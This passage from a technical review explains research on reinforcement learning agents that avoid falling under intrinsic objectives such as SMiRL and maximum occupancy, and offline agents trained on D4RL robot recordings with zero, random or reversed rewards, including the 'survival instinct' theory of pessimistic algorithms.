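Berseth and colleagues counted a fall when any part except the feet touched the ground, or when the robot dropped at least 5 m below the platform or cliff. SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with falls in all three settings, averaged over 12 random seeds. The robot braced itself at the edge of the cliff, stayed on the pedestal and jumped forward on the treadmill to stay on it longer. Agents rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. SMiRL alone did not produce a good walking gait on the treadmill, but adding a novelty reward improved the gait.

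They then retrained the humanoid in fixed-length episodes that did not end when it fell. Falls still became rarer on the cliff and the pedestal, although the agent had trouble learning on the treadmill. In the first two settings, then, the objective discouraged falling even without termination. Falling off a cliff takes the body through many unusual configurations, which the objective penalizes.

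That reason depends on the setting. On flat ground with no disturbances, lying still would be at least as predictable as standing. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments and note that the method may find trivial solutions in static ones. The cliff and the thrown boxes therefore help discourage lying still, as health limits do for Hopper.

Termination can work against this objective. In the version of Tetris used by Berseth and colleagues, the reward is the log probability of a pattern of filled squares. This is never above zero, so an agent can get a higher total reward by losing early. They describe agents that quickly stacked pieces into a single tower. When they changed the game so that the board reset after a loss but the episode continued, the agent learned to play almost perfectly. In the shooting game VizDoom, they had to make the player invulnerable during training because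 agents otherwise ended the episode as soon as they could.

### Maximizing the variety of actions

The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues rewards variety instead of familiarity. It is the rule that their agents followed in the four-room arena, where they avoided death because it left them with no further choices. In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximizes only the entropy of its actions picks each action with a probability that depends on the value of the next state $s'$:

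$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\gamma V^*(s')/\alpha\right)$$

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a failure state has a value of zero under every policy. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and one action leads to failure while another leads to a state with a value of 10. The agent picks the second action about 20,000 times as often as the first. If both actions lead to equally valuable states, it picks them equally often. The agent can therefore act almost at random until it gets close to failure, when it has to choose actions that avoid it.

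Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained comparison agents that received a reward of 1 while alive and 0 on death. Both kinds of agent faced the same failure states, so the differences between them show what the entropy objective adds.

One test used a cart that balances a hinged pole. The agent failed if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The entropy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side and used much of the track. The comparison agent held the pole nearly upright through most of a 200,000-step episode, because that position is furthest from failure. Its behavior remained much less varied even when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added enough random actions to match the two agents' average lifetimes.

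They then trained a four-legged robot adapted from Gymnasium, using soft actor-critic with a task reward of zero. An episode failed if the torso touched the ground or rose above a maximum height. The robot learned to steady itself and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. The comparison agent, again matched for lifetime, made much shorter excursions, and its speeds clustered around zero. This supports the prediction that a robot rewarded only for being alive will mostly stay in place.

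In this experiment, the failure states kept the robot upright and the entropy objective kept its legs moving. Neither specified a direction, so the robot wandered. Its four legs give it a wide base, so it can probably vary its torques a great deal without falling. Hopper can vary its actions much less before it falls, so the result may not carry over to it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then gave the four-legged robot a store of energy and a source of food, and made starvation a second failure state. When the robot started far from the food, it walked directly there, although nothing rewarded it for eating or for moving forward. Afterward it went back to wandering. The second failure state gave the robot a destination, which a rule about falling could not do. The team measured its speeds only in trials where it found the food, so the speeds don't show how reliably it found it.

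## Offline training on zero, random and reversed rewards

In the skill discovery experiments, the robot still learned by trying movements and falling over. An offline agent learns only from recordings of earlier robots, many of which fell. Li and colleagues took recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, replaced the rewards with wrong ones and trained five kinds of offline agent on them. Some agents stayed up far longer than the recorded robots and moved forward at about the same speed. Others stood still or fell within a fraction of a second.

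### Datasets, rewards and algorithms

D4RL has five datasets for each robot. The random dataset comes from an untrained policy, the medium dataset from a partly trained one, and the expert dataset from a fully trained one. Medium-expert combines the medium and expert data. Medium-replay contains the episodes from the medium policy's training, so it includes many different behaviors.

The three wrong rewards were again zero, random and reversed. Under the reversed reward, a Hopper gets about −1 per step for standing still and −3 for hopping at 2 m/s. Shin and colleagues had earlier reported good results with zero and random rewards on the same benchmark, but Li and colleagues tested more algorithms and added the reversed reward.

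The five algorithms use the recordings in different ways:

- ATAC trains a policy against a critic, a network that estimates values. The critic rates the policy as low as the data allow, compared with the recorded actions.
- PSPI also uses a pessimistic critic, but the critic lowers the policy's own value instead of its advantage over the recorded actions.
- IQL estimates values from recorded actions only, then copies those actions and gives more weight to the better ones.
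- CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not contain.
- Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and a target return, without estimating values.

ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while IQL and CQL are popular in practice. ATAC and PSPI also start with 100,000 steps of behavior cloning, so their policies imitate the recorded movement before the reward has much influence.

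Each final result averages ten random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents across all their benchmarks, including about 6,600 used only to choose settings for the algorithms.

### Longer survival at the speed of the data

The hopper-medium dataset gave the clearest positive result. The recorded Hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average, or less than four seconds. ATAC reached almost the full 1,000 steps with every wrong reward:

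| Hopper-medium | Mean episode length | Normalized score | Implied forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 457 | 44.3 | 2.1 m/s |
| Behavior cloning | 541 | 53.3 | 2.2 m/s |
| ATAC, true reward | 808 | 84.8 | 2.4 m/s |
| ATAC, zero reward | 1,000 | 94.0 | 2.0 m/s |
| ATAC, random reward | 999 | 92.3 | 2.0 m/s |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 998 | 91.5 | 2.0 m/s |

The speeds are calculated from the other two columns. The score gives the return, and subtracting the alive bonus of 1 per step leaves the reward for forward speed, apart from a negligible control cost.

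The agents trained on wrong rewards were actually hopping, since a motionless Hopper scores only 31. They hopped slightly slower than the recorded robot but kept going for twice as long, so they scored twice as much. With the true reward, ATAC's robot hopped about 20% faster but fell more often, which is why the wrong rewards produced higher scores here.

On the project page *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, which has videos of these agents, Li, Misra and colleagues report no qualitative difference between the policies trained on different rewards. They conclude that the agents were not simply imitating the policy that produced the data, because the trained policies look different from it. The agents' speeds suggest that they learned their pace from the data but avoided the mistakes that led to falls.

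Walker2d-medium gave a similar result. The recorded robot lasted 840 steps and scored 62.0. ATAC lasted at least 998 steps with each wrong reward and scored between 72.7 and 76.8, which implies speeds of 2.3 to 2.5 m/s, close to the 2.4 m/s in the data. With the true reward it reached 3.1 m/s and scored 86.8. The recorded robot rarely fell early, so ATAC had less survival time to gain and could not make up for its lower speed with the wrong rewards.

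### Surviving by standing still

Survival increased most on hopper-random, where the recorded robot fell after 22 steps on average and ATAC trained on the reversed reward lasted 959. But ATAC scored only 30.5, a return of about 972. Nearly all of that return is alive bonus, and the rest corresponds to about 10 cm of forward travel in almost eight seconds.

ATAC agents trained with a reward of zero lasted 714 steps and had a return of about 715. Those trained with a random reward lasted 553 steps and travelled about 20 cm. So the agents had learned to balance from recordings of a robot that could hardly stay up, but on average they barely travelled.

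PSPI did the same on hopper-medium-replay. Its episodes lasted all 1,000 steps with the reversed, zero and true rewards. It scored 31.0 with the reversed reward, almost exactly the score of a motionless robot, 32.4 with zero reward, and 101.4 with the true reward. The robot hopped at a normal speed only when trained on the true reward.

Agents did not always learn even to balance. On walker2d-random, no algorithm averaged more than 241 steps with any reward, including the true one, and no score exceeded 7.2.

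### The reversed reward still has an effect

ATAC's similar scores on hopper-medium might suggest that it ignored the rewards. The medium-expert datasets show otherwise, because they contain two distinct levels of performance for the agent to choose between. ATAC's scores with the reversed reward were:

| Robot | Medium data | Medium-expert data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 91.5 | 90.4 | 110.9 |
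| Walker2d | 72.7 | 72.7 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 41.4 | 41.0 | 93.1 |

On the mixed data, each robot scored almost the same as it did without the expert recordings. The reversed reward favors slower movement, and the agents apparently chose the slower of the two recorded gaits. They didn't stop moving or run backward, probably because these datasets contain few examples of either.

On medium-replay, which includes slower and less skilled behavior, the reversed reward hurt performance more. ATAC still kept Hopper up for 910 steps, but its score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1, and its implied speed fell from 2.3 to 0.7 m/s. With zero and random rewards, the scores were 65.7 and 77.2, and the implied speeds were 1.3 and 1.7 m/s.

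All these scores are still well above behavior cloning, which reached 26.7 on the same data. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data leave the agent more ways to survive, so it needs a better reward to choose among them. This goes against the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible.

### HalfCheetah without falls

HalfCheetah's episodes never terminate early, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps and a wrong reward can't raise the score by making episodes longer. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and between 41.4 and 43.1 with the wrong rewards. Behavior cloning scored 42.2. So the agents trained on wrong rewards ran about as well as the recorded robot, but did not improve on it.

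The robot ran without a task reward because the recordings showed it running, and termination cannot explain this result. The recordings probably explain much of Hopper's forward movement on hopper-medium too, where ATAC also kept the recorded speed.

Agents trained on wrong rewards did much worse on halfcheetah-medium-expert. ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 46.4 with zero reward, 44.9 with random reward and 41.0 with the reversed reward. All three scores are far below behavior cloning's 67.9. CQL was an exception with zero reward, scoring 81.2 compared with 75.2 with the true reward, but it fell to 42.4 with the reversed reward.

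On halfcheetah-random, the recordings contain almost no useful running to copy. CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with zero reward and −5.4 with the reversed reward. ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, including the true one, which is the same score a motionless HalfCheetah gets. An algorithm can thus score the same across rewards because it learned nothing useful from any of them.

Agents trained on the expert data scored high on all three robots. On halfcheetah-expert, behavior cloning scored 92.9 and ATAC scored at least 92.4 with each wrong reward. Copying expert data is enough to score this well, so these results are weak evidence of what an agent can learn beyond imitation.

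### IQL and CQL

IQL and CQL were much less reliable with wrong rewards. On hopper-medium, CQL lasted 962 steps and scored 89.0 with the reversed reward, but scored 55.0 with zero reward and 36.9 with random reward. On hopper-expert, where the recorded robot lasted 973 steps, CQL fell after about 19 steps with zero reward. On Walker2d, CQL scored between −0.2 and 4.3 with zero and random rewards, except on expert data.

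To test whether CQL's neural network architecture caused its failure, Li and colleagues gave CQL the same architecture as ATAC and PSPI. CQL still failed on walker2d-medium, scoring 5.0, −0.2 and 13.3 with the three wrong rewards.

IQL often did about as well as behavior cloning when the reward was zero. It scored 53.1 on hopper-medium and 106.2 on walker2d-medium-expert, against 53.3 and 103.0 for behavior cloning. This is expected from its method. If every reward is zero, every correct value estimate is also zero, so IQL rates no recorded action above another and copies them all with equal weight.

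On hopper-expert, however, IQL scored 66.7 and behavior cloning 110.6. IQL's value estimates may have drifted away from zero, which would give some actions extra weight for no good reason. IQL with zero reward rarely did much better than behavior cloning.

### Decision Transformer

Decision Transformer was the least sensitive to the reward. On hopper-medium, it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 with all four rewards. The algorithm does not use pessimism, so pessimism cannot explain this result.

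With zero reward, every recording has a return of zero, so the target return carries no information. Decision Transformer then amounts to behavior cloning with a memory of recent steps. Yet it scored 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay, where ordinary behavior cloning scored 26.7, and 53.9 on walker2d-medium-replay, where ordinary behavior cloning scored 19.3.

The memory may help the network recognize which of the many recorded policies it is following and continue in the same way. The standard version also receives the current step number. Late in an episode, only recordings in which the robot has stayed up are left to copy, so knowing the step number could favor good behavior. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. Discussing another benchmark, they suggest that Decision Transformer may be insensitive to rewards because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns.

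### Removing the falls from the data

For training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the final transition of each Hopper and Walker2d episode that ended in a fall. With those transitions left in, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. They could not remove only the termination signal, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the real next state after a fall.

As a result, these agents never saw an episode terminate during training. The remaining data contained no falls, so the agents could not learn that falling stops future reward, and the random reward could not work like an alive bonus. Termination affected training only by cutting off the recordings before the robot lay on the ground.

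Removing the falls also makes the comparison with the true reward unfair, because the ordinary true-reward agents trained on data that still included them. Li and colleagues therefore trained another set of agents on the true reward with the falls removed. The table gives mean episode lengths:

| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward, falls removed |
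|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-random | 79 | 567 | 714 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 808 | 840 | 1,000 |
| IQL, walker2d-medium-expert | 1,000 | 334 | 989 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 991 | 130 | 105 |
| CQL, hopper-expert | 907 | 18 | 19 |

On walker2d-medium, CQL fell early with zero reward (a score of 2.0), but it fell almost as early with the true reward once the falls were missing from the data (2.1). The missing falls seem to have caused most of the poor performance, so this result is only weak evidence of how sensitive CQL is to the reward.

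Without the falls, IQL did much better with zero reward than with the true reward, scoring 106.2 against 28.0 on walker2d-medium-expert. Li and colleagues suggest that value estimates become less stable without termination signals. A fall gives the algorithm a fixed target, whereas every other target depends on another estimate. With zero reward, the estimates can stay near zero and do less harm even without a fixed target.

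ATAC and PSPI were more robust to the change, possibly because their settings include upper and lower bounds on the target values. With the true reward, their results were broadly similar whether or not the data included falls, as Li and colleagues say, except on hopper-random, where removing the falls raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8. Only the reversed reward, at 30.5, was clearly better than that 18.8. The random reward gave 18.4 and zero reward 22.6, with standard errors of about 4.

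With the falls removed from hopper-medium, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and 91.5 to 94.0 with the wrong ones. The wrong rewards still did at least as well, although their advantage was smaller.

Li and colleagues applied the same kind of filtering to an offline version of SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated vehicles must avoid unsafe situations. They removed every transition that carried a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the task reward. ATAC met the benchmark's safety limit on 9 of 16 datasets. On the four tasks that involved driving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit. Removing bad outcomes from the data can therefore lead to safe behavior, but did not do so reliably.

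### Choosing settings by the true score

The wrong rewards contained no useful information about the task, but the true reward still influenced the choice of settings for the algorithms. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of every algorithm except Decision Transformer. They kept the setting that performed best in the real task, then trained ten new agents with it, using new seeds to guard against a lucky run.

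ATAC's setting, $\beta$, controls how closely the critic has to fit the recorded rewards and transitions. A smaller $\beta$ gives the rewards less influence and keeps the policy closer to imitation. The smallest value, 0.1, was selected on 11 of the 15 locomotion datasets with the reversed reward, but on only four with the true reward. Selection therefore tended to favor settings that reduced the influence of the rewards when they were misleading.

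Choosing settings by task score could matter most when one setting makes the robot hop and another makes it stand still. The wrong reward alone would give no basis for choosing between them. But selection can't explain all the results. There were only a few settings to choose from, and even the selected PSPI agent stood still on hopper-medium-replay. Decision Transformer also did well with wrong rewards without any tuning. A stricter test would use one setting for all datasets and rewards, or choose settings without using the task score.

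The tuning was also noisy, because it used only two seeds per setting. On hopper-medium-expert with the random reward, PSPI scored 101.1 and lasted 925 steps during tuning, but the ten new agents averaged a score of 58.8 and lasted 546 steps. Li and colleagues mention the small number of tuning seeds as a possible reason for the drop.

### Robot arms and success as an ending

Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like opening doors and inserting pegs. For each task, they recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 attempts with noise added to its actions. ATAC trained with wrong rewards often did better than behavior cloning. On the peg task, it succeeded in 83% to 92% of test episodes with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for behavior cloning and 82% for ATAC with the true reward.

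In these data, termination marked success rather than failure. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that the episode ended with a termination signal when the arm succeeded, while failed attempts ran until the 500-step time limit. They write that the original data, which lacked this signal, would generally not favor success because every recording would have the same length.

The random and reversed rewards were never negative at any step, because Li and colleagues had rescaled the true reward to between −1 and 0. An ordinary agent would therefore have reason to delay success, just as Hopper has reason to delay a fall when it receives an alive bonus. ATAC often succeeded anyway, so one cannot predict its behavior from the rewards alone.

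The results varied by task. When the arm had to pick an object out of a bin, behavior cloning succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded at most 49% of the time, whichever reward it was trained on. CQL almost never succeeded at this or several other tasks, even with the true reward. Failures like these are probably due to the algorithms or the difficulty of the task rather than to the wrong rewards.

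### How later researchers have used the result

Li and colleagues recommend training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to see how much of its performance depends on the reward. They summarize the comparison in a single number:

$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat{J}^*}{\max\{\hat{J}^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}$$

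Here $\hat{J}^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the three values of $J$ are the true returns of agents trained on the wrong rewards. The number is large when even the worst wrong reward leads to a nearly optimal policy. With the return of D4RL's expert as $\hat{J}^*$, the number is about 12 for ATAC on hopper-medium and about 2 on hopper-medium-replay.

Li and colleagues intend this value to measure the dataset, but it also depends on the algorithm. On hopper-medium, CQL's weakest result gives a value of about 1.6. Tuning also affects the value, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the true score.

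No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full set of locomotion experiments or challenged their main result. Later researchers have mostly treated that result as a reason to change how they test agents that learn rewards from human preferences. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Choi, Jung and colleagues argue that D4RL is a poor test of a learned reward because agents can do well on it even when the reward is completely wrong. They built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite to make the quality of the reward matter more.

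*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also avoids D4RL for this reason and mainly uses the DeepMind Control Suite, whose Hopper episodes continue after a fall. Zhou and Biyik (2026) still use D4RL in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, but they also train IQL on zero rewards for a reference score. On most tasks, agents trained on learned rewards scored between the zero-reward and true-reward agents. Comparing them with the zero-reward agent helps isolate what the learned reward adds.

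## Why pessimistic offline learning keeps the robot upright

Li and colleagues argue that their Hoppers stayed up even with wrong rewards because the algorithms steer the robot away from anything the recordings do not cover, and the recordings stop when the robot falls. The robot therefore has to stay on its feet to remain within the recorded states.

### Avoiding what the data do not cover

If an offline agent overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, nothing corrects the error, and the agent will tend to choose that action because it maximizes estimated value. Pessimism guards against this by assigning low values outside the data support, the set of state-action pairs that occur in the dataset with positive probability. Some algorithms subtract a penalty for rarely recorded actions, and others exclude those actions.

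Bootstrapping spreads the low values backward. If every action recorded in a state soon leads out of the data, that state also gets a low value. Training therefore favors policies that keep the agent inside the data at every future step. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0$$

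Here $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\mu$ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 for a pair outside the data support and 0 for a pair inside it. Because the cost is never negative, the constraint rules out any chance of leaving the support. The agent still maximizes the wrong reward, but only among policies that stay inside the support. If the reward is zero, all these policies score equally. If it is reversed, the agent tends to choose the slowest one, which fits ATAC's choice of the slower recorded gait on the medium-expert data.

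The algorithms do not contain this constraint explicitly. The proof replaces it with a penalty, using the reward $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$, which equals the wrong reward on the data and is $\lambda$ lower everywhere else. The penalized reward therefore agrees with all the labels in the recordings. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward that agrees with its labels, within a certain range, so it has to do well under this one.

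The penalty $\lambda$ must be large enough that leaving the data always gives a lower return than staying in it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an episode lasts $H$ steps, a robot that stays in the data collects at least $-H$, and one that leaves collects at most $H - \lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above $2H$ is therefore enough, which for a 1,000-step episode means any value above 2,000.

ATAC and PSPI discount future rewards, so they need less extreme values. With zero or random rewards, their settings allow the critic's target values to fall as low as −200, while no recorded reward is below 0. If the lowest reversed reward is −3, the limit drops to −600, while receiving −3 forever adds up to only −300 after discounting. The critic can therefore assign a lower value to leaving the data than to receiving the lowest recorded reward forever.

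### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the data cover every state-action pair the best policy visits, that the algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic, and that the data have a positive bias, meaning roughly that policies which stay inside the data also do well on the task. It also requires, as a technical condition, that leaving the data slightly does not bring a large gain in the wrong reward. Under these conditions, the learned policy is nearly as good as the best one under the true reward, and it rarely leaves the data. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

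Only the claim about performance needs the positive bias. An agent can stay inside the data under any reward, as long as some policy can. Li and colleagues therefore call offline learning "intrinsically safe" when the data contain only safe states.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds for long episodes, because it discounts late departures from the data. In the discounted version, the theorem bounds

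$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(\text{the robot has left the data by step } t)$$

For a Hopper that always leaves the data at step 500, this quantity is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so an agent could have a very good guarantee and still fall halfway through every episode. Li and colleagues also prove an undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length, but the agents they trained on Hopper used a discount factor of 0.99. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain why robots stayed up for 1,000 steps.

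### Recordings that stop at a fall

A policy that stays within the data keeps a robot upright only if the data contain no fallen robots. Under the policy that produced hopper-medium, the robot usually fell within a few seconds. But each recording ends at the fall, and Li and colleagues removed the final transition, so the remaining data are thousands of short recordings of a robot on its feet.

The resulting pattern, in which longer episodes also have higher task returns, is called length bias. On hopper-medium, the return is almost proportional to episode length. The bias is weaker on the medium-replay datasets, which mix many policies, and absent on HalfCheetah.

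Truncation at the time limit also ends a recording, but it need not make the last state look bad, because other recordings usually continue from similar states. For example, a Hopper in mid-stride at step 1,000 resembles one in mid-stride at step 400. Termination leaves a gap in the data because no recording shows how to continue when the robot is tipping past its limit.

### Finding the key in a grid world

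Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a 5-by-5 grid. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The reward is +1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. Once the agent reaches the key, it stays there for the rest of the episode with no further penalty.

The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it takes an identical route into the lava, where the recording stops.

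Behavior cloning takes the most common recorded action in each state. Where the routes split, the action that leads to the lava was recorded 400 times and the other 100 times, so the program heads for the lava. The data covers each step on the way but nothing after that, so the program then acts at random. Its average return is −1.19, the total penalty for touching lava once and taking 19 other steps.

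The offline algorithm, PEVI, computes a value for each state, action and time step, working backward from the end of the episode. It applies three rules:

- After step 20, the value is 0.
- If the data contain no action for a state at a given time step, the value is set below the worst return that a recorded path could produce.
- Otherwise, the value of an action is its average reward plus the value of what follows, minus a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action occurs in the data.

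The second rule applies to the lava square because no recording continues from it. Suppose the routes split at step 4, the agent touches lava at step 5, and $\beta$ is 1. With zero reward, the value of the lava square at step 6 is then −16. The route to the key has 17 steps left, each with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The route to the lava has two steps, each with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, followed by the −16.

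| Reward in the data | Value of the route to the key | Value of the route to the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.7 | −16.1 |
| Random, averaging 0.5 | 6.8 | −15.1 |
| Reversed | −2.65 | −16.1 |

The agent chooses the key in all three cases, even with the reversed reward, which gives +1 for touching lava. In the actual experiment, PEVI achieved the optimal return of 0.92 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

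The result depends on where the recordings stop. If the 400 lava episodes had all continued along the same path for the full 20 steps, the zero-reward value of that route would be $-0.05 \times 17 = -0.85$. The route is more common in the data, so its value would be higher than $-1.7$ and PEVI would walk into the lava.

The grid world is easier than Hopper in that its dataset already contains complete routes to the key. To balance for most of an episode on hopper-random, an agent has to combine actions from many very short recordings and generalize to states that none of them contain exactly.

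### If the falls stayed in the data

Termination affects these agents mainly because the final transitions are missing from the data. If they were kept, the learning algorithm would treat each fall as an absorbing state, which the robot never leaves. Falling would then be another way to stay within the data forever, and the data would contain many examples of it, since most episodes in hopper-medium end in a fall.

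If the data covered falls, pessimism would not stop the agent from having the same incentives as an online learner. It would have no reason to stay up with zero reward and a reason to fall at once with reversed reward.

Li and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they removed the falls whenever they trained on wrong rewards. A simple check would be to train ATAC on hopper-medium with reversed rewards and the falls left in. If the robot still stayed up, something other than the missing falls would have to explain it.

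The same reasoning explains why Li and colleagues marked success as terminal for the robot arms. An arm could then stay within the data forever by succeeding.

### An artificial halting state

Pessimism most closely resembles termination in *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), an offline algorithm that ends a simulated rollout when the robot goes beyond what the data cover. The algorithm first trains a model of how the robot moves, then labels each state-action pair as known if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there and as unknown otherwise. When the simulated robot reaches an unknown pair, it goes to an absorbing state called HALT and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step from then on.

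Suppose that all other rewards are zero, $\kappa$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. HALT then has a value of −100, and staying in the known region has a value of 0. For an online Hopper with an alive bonus of 1, the value is 0 after a fall and 100 for staying up. Each online value is exactly 100 higher, which does not affect the choice between policies. A MOReL agent with zero reward therefore has the same incentive to stay in the known region as an online agent with an alive bonus has to stay healthy.

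The penalty has to match the scale of the reward. With a reversed reward of −3 per step, hopping forever is worth −300, so an agent with $\kappa = 1$ would do better to leave the data, which is worth −100.

The halting rule also applies in different states from Hopper's health limits. A Hopper that leaps higher than any recorded robot may be healthy, but MOReL may still send it to HALT. MOReL may also let a robot lie on the ground if the data include what happens after a fall.

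Kidambi and colleagues prove two bounds, both of which hold apart from errors in the model. A policy's value in this altered world is at most its real value, and the best policy's value falls short of its real value by at most $\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $T$ is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second bound is about 181 if that happens after 10 steps and about 1.3 if it happens after 500. Pessimism can therefore make the best policy look much worse than it is when the data cover only the beginning of a good run.

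Li and colleagues prove that a version of MOReL that also learns the reward has the survival instinct, but they didn't train it on wrong rewards. Their experiments used only algorithms without a model of the robot's movement.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends the simulated robot to an absorbing state when it leaves the region where predictions are reliable, but gives that state a reward of 0 instead of a large penalty. Like ordinary termination, this discourages leaving only when the robot would otherwise earn positive reward. Unless another part of the algorithm adds a penalty, this method should not produce the survival instinct when rewards are zero or reversed.

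### How strongly the data favor good behavior

Staying inside the data makes a robot do well only if the data are suitable. Li and colleagues call a dataset $1/\epsilon$-positively biased when, for any wrong reward in a given set, every policy that solves the constrained problem comes within $\epsilon$ of the best true return. The reward therefore matters less when $\epsilon$ is smaller. They also allow an extra error for policies that solve the problem only approximately.

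For episodes of fixed length, it is enough that every full-length recording has a nearly optimal return. It is also enough to stop each recording before the robot takes an action after which even the best policy would do poorly. Li and colleagues write that the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, except for medium-replay, meet such conditions. That claim seems too generous for hopper-random, where ATAC with the reversed reward stayed up almost to the time limit but barely moved.

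Their empirical estimate of the bias, the best possible return divided by how far the worst wrong-reward agent falls short of it, is about 12 for ATAC on hopper-medium. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where ATAC's worst score was 41.0, it is only $100/(100-41.0) \approx 1.7$. An agent that scores 0 would give an estimate of 1. The estimate measures how close the robot comes to the best return, whatever the reason. On walker2d-medium, ATAC stayed up for almost the whole episode with every wrong reward, but the estimate is 3.7 because the recorded gait was slow. On halfcheetah-expert, the estimate is about 13 even though episodes never end in a fall, because the recordings show expert running and any agent that stays close to them will run well.

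If the recordings stop whenever the robot does what the designer wants, the bias may also make a pessimistic agent avoid that behavior, even when it learns from the correct reward.

### Zero labels on part of the data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues had already used zero rewards on purpose in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They found that when only some recordings in a dataset have reward labels, setting the missing rewards to zero often works well, without any model to predict them. The false labels introduce a bias, but the additional recordings give the agent more data. Weighting the recordings differently reduced the bias.

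Their agents still learned from true rewards on the labeled part of the data. Li and colleagues describe the method as filling in the lowest possible reward for the rest, which makes it pessimistic about rewards as well as unfamiliar actions. When every label is zero, all policies that stay inside the data earn the same reward. A few true labels can make some of them earn more than others, for example by rewarding hopping over standing.

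*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a simplified setting where rewards and movements depend linearly on known features. In that setting, recordings without rewards can show how the environment responds to actions, but they can't reduce uncertainty about the reward. This fits the Hopper results, where recordings with meaningless rewards still show which movements keep a robot upright, but not that the designer wanted it to move forward.

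### Testing the explanation

If the wrong reward has little influence, an agent should move at the average pace of the data and keep going for longer. At the recorded robot's average reward per step, a 1,000-step run would score 96 on hopper-medium, where ATAC scored 91.5 to 94.0 with the wrong rewards. On walker2d-medium, it would score 74, and ATAC scored 72.7 to 76.8.

The same calculation gives 74 for hopper-medium-replay, where ATAC and PSPI scored from 31.0 to 77.2 with the wrong rewards. The explanation predicts this wider spread, because the recordings are more varied. It also correctly predicts that training HalfCheetah with wrong rewards yields little or no improvement over the recorded robot.

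The theory explains less well why Hopper hopped at all. The data support includes every action with positive probability, however rare. If the recorded policy occasionally produced every possible torque, the support would include almost every healthy state the robot could reach, and the constraint would require only that it not fall. Standing would satisfy that constraint as well as hopping does. In a finite dataset, however, rare movements hardly appear, and a pessimistic algorithm avoids them too. The hopping therefore probably comes from movements that are common in the recordings.

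Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that survives. On walker2d-random, for example, no agent learned to stay up for long. Perhaps the recordings did not contain enough information for the robot to learn to balance, or perhaps they did and the algorithms failed to find a policy that worked. The theorem doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't predict that agents trained on wrong rewards will do better than those trained on the true one, as they did on hopper-medium.

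IQL fits the explanation less well. It has no explicit pessimism, and Li and colleagues' proof of a survival instinct does not cover it. Yet on hopper-medium-expert with the reversed reward, it kept the robot upright for 883 steps, compared with 622 in the data and 542 for behavior cloning. Li and colleagues suggest that such algorithms can sometimes be pessimistic enough in practice. IQL evaluates only recorded actions, which partly protects it from overestimating unfamiliar ones.

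CQL is explicitly pessimistic, but it failed on most of the Walker2d datasets. Without an independent measure of pessimism, one could explain this or any other failure by saying that the algorithm was not pessimistic enough. A better test would use one algorithm and one dataset, vary only the degree of pessimism, and measure how long the robot stayed up.

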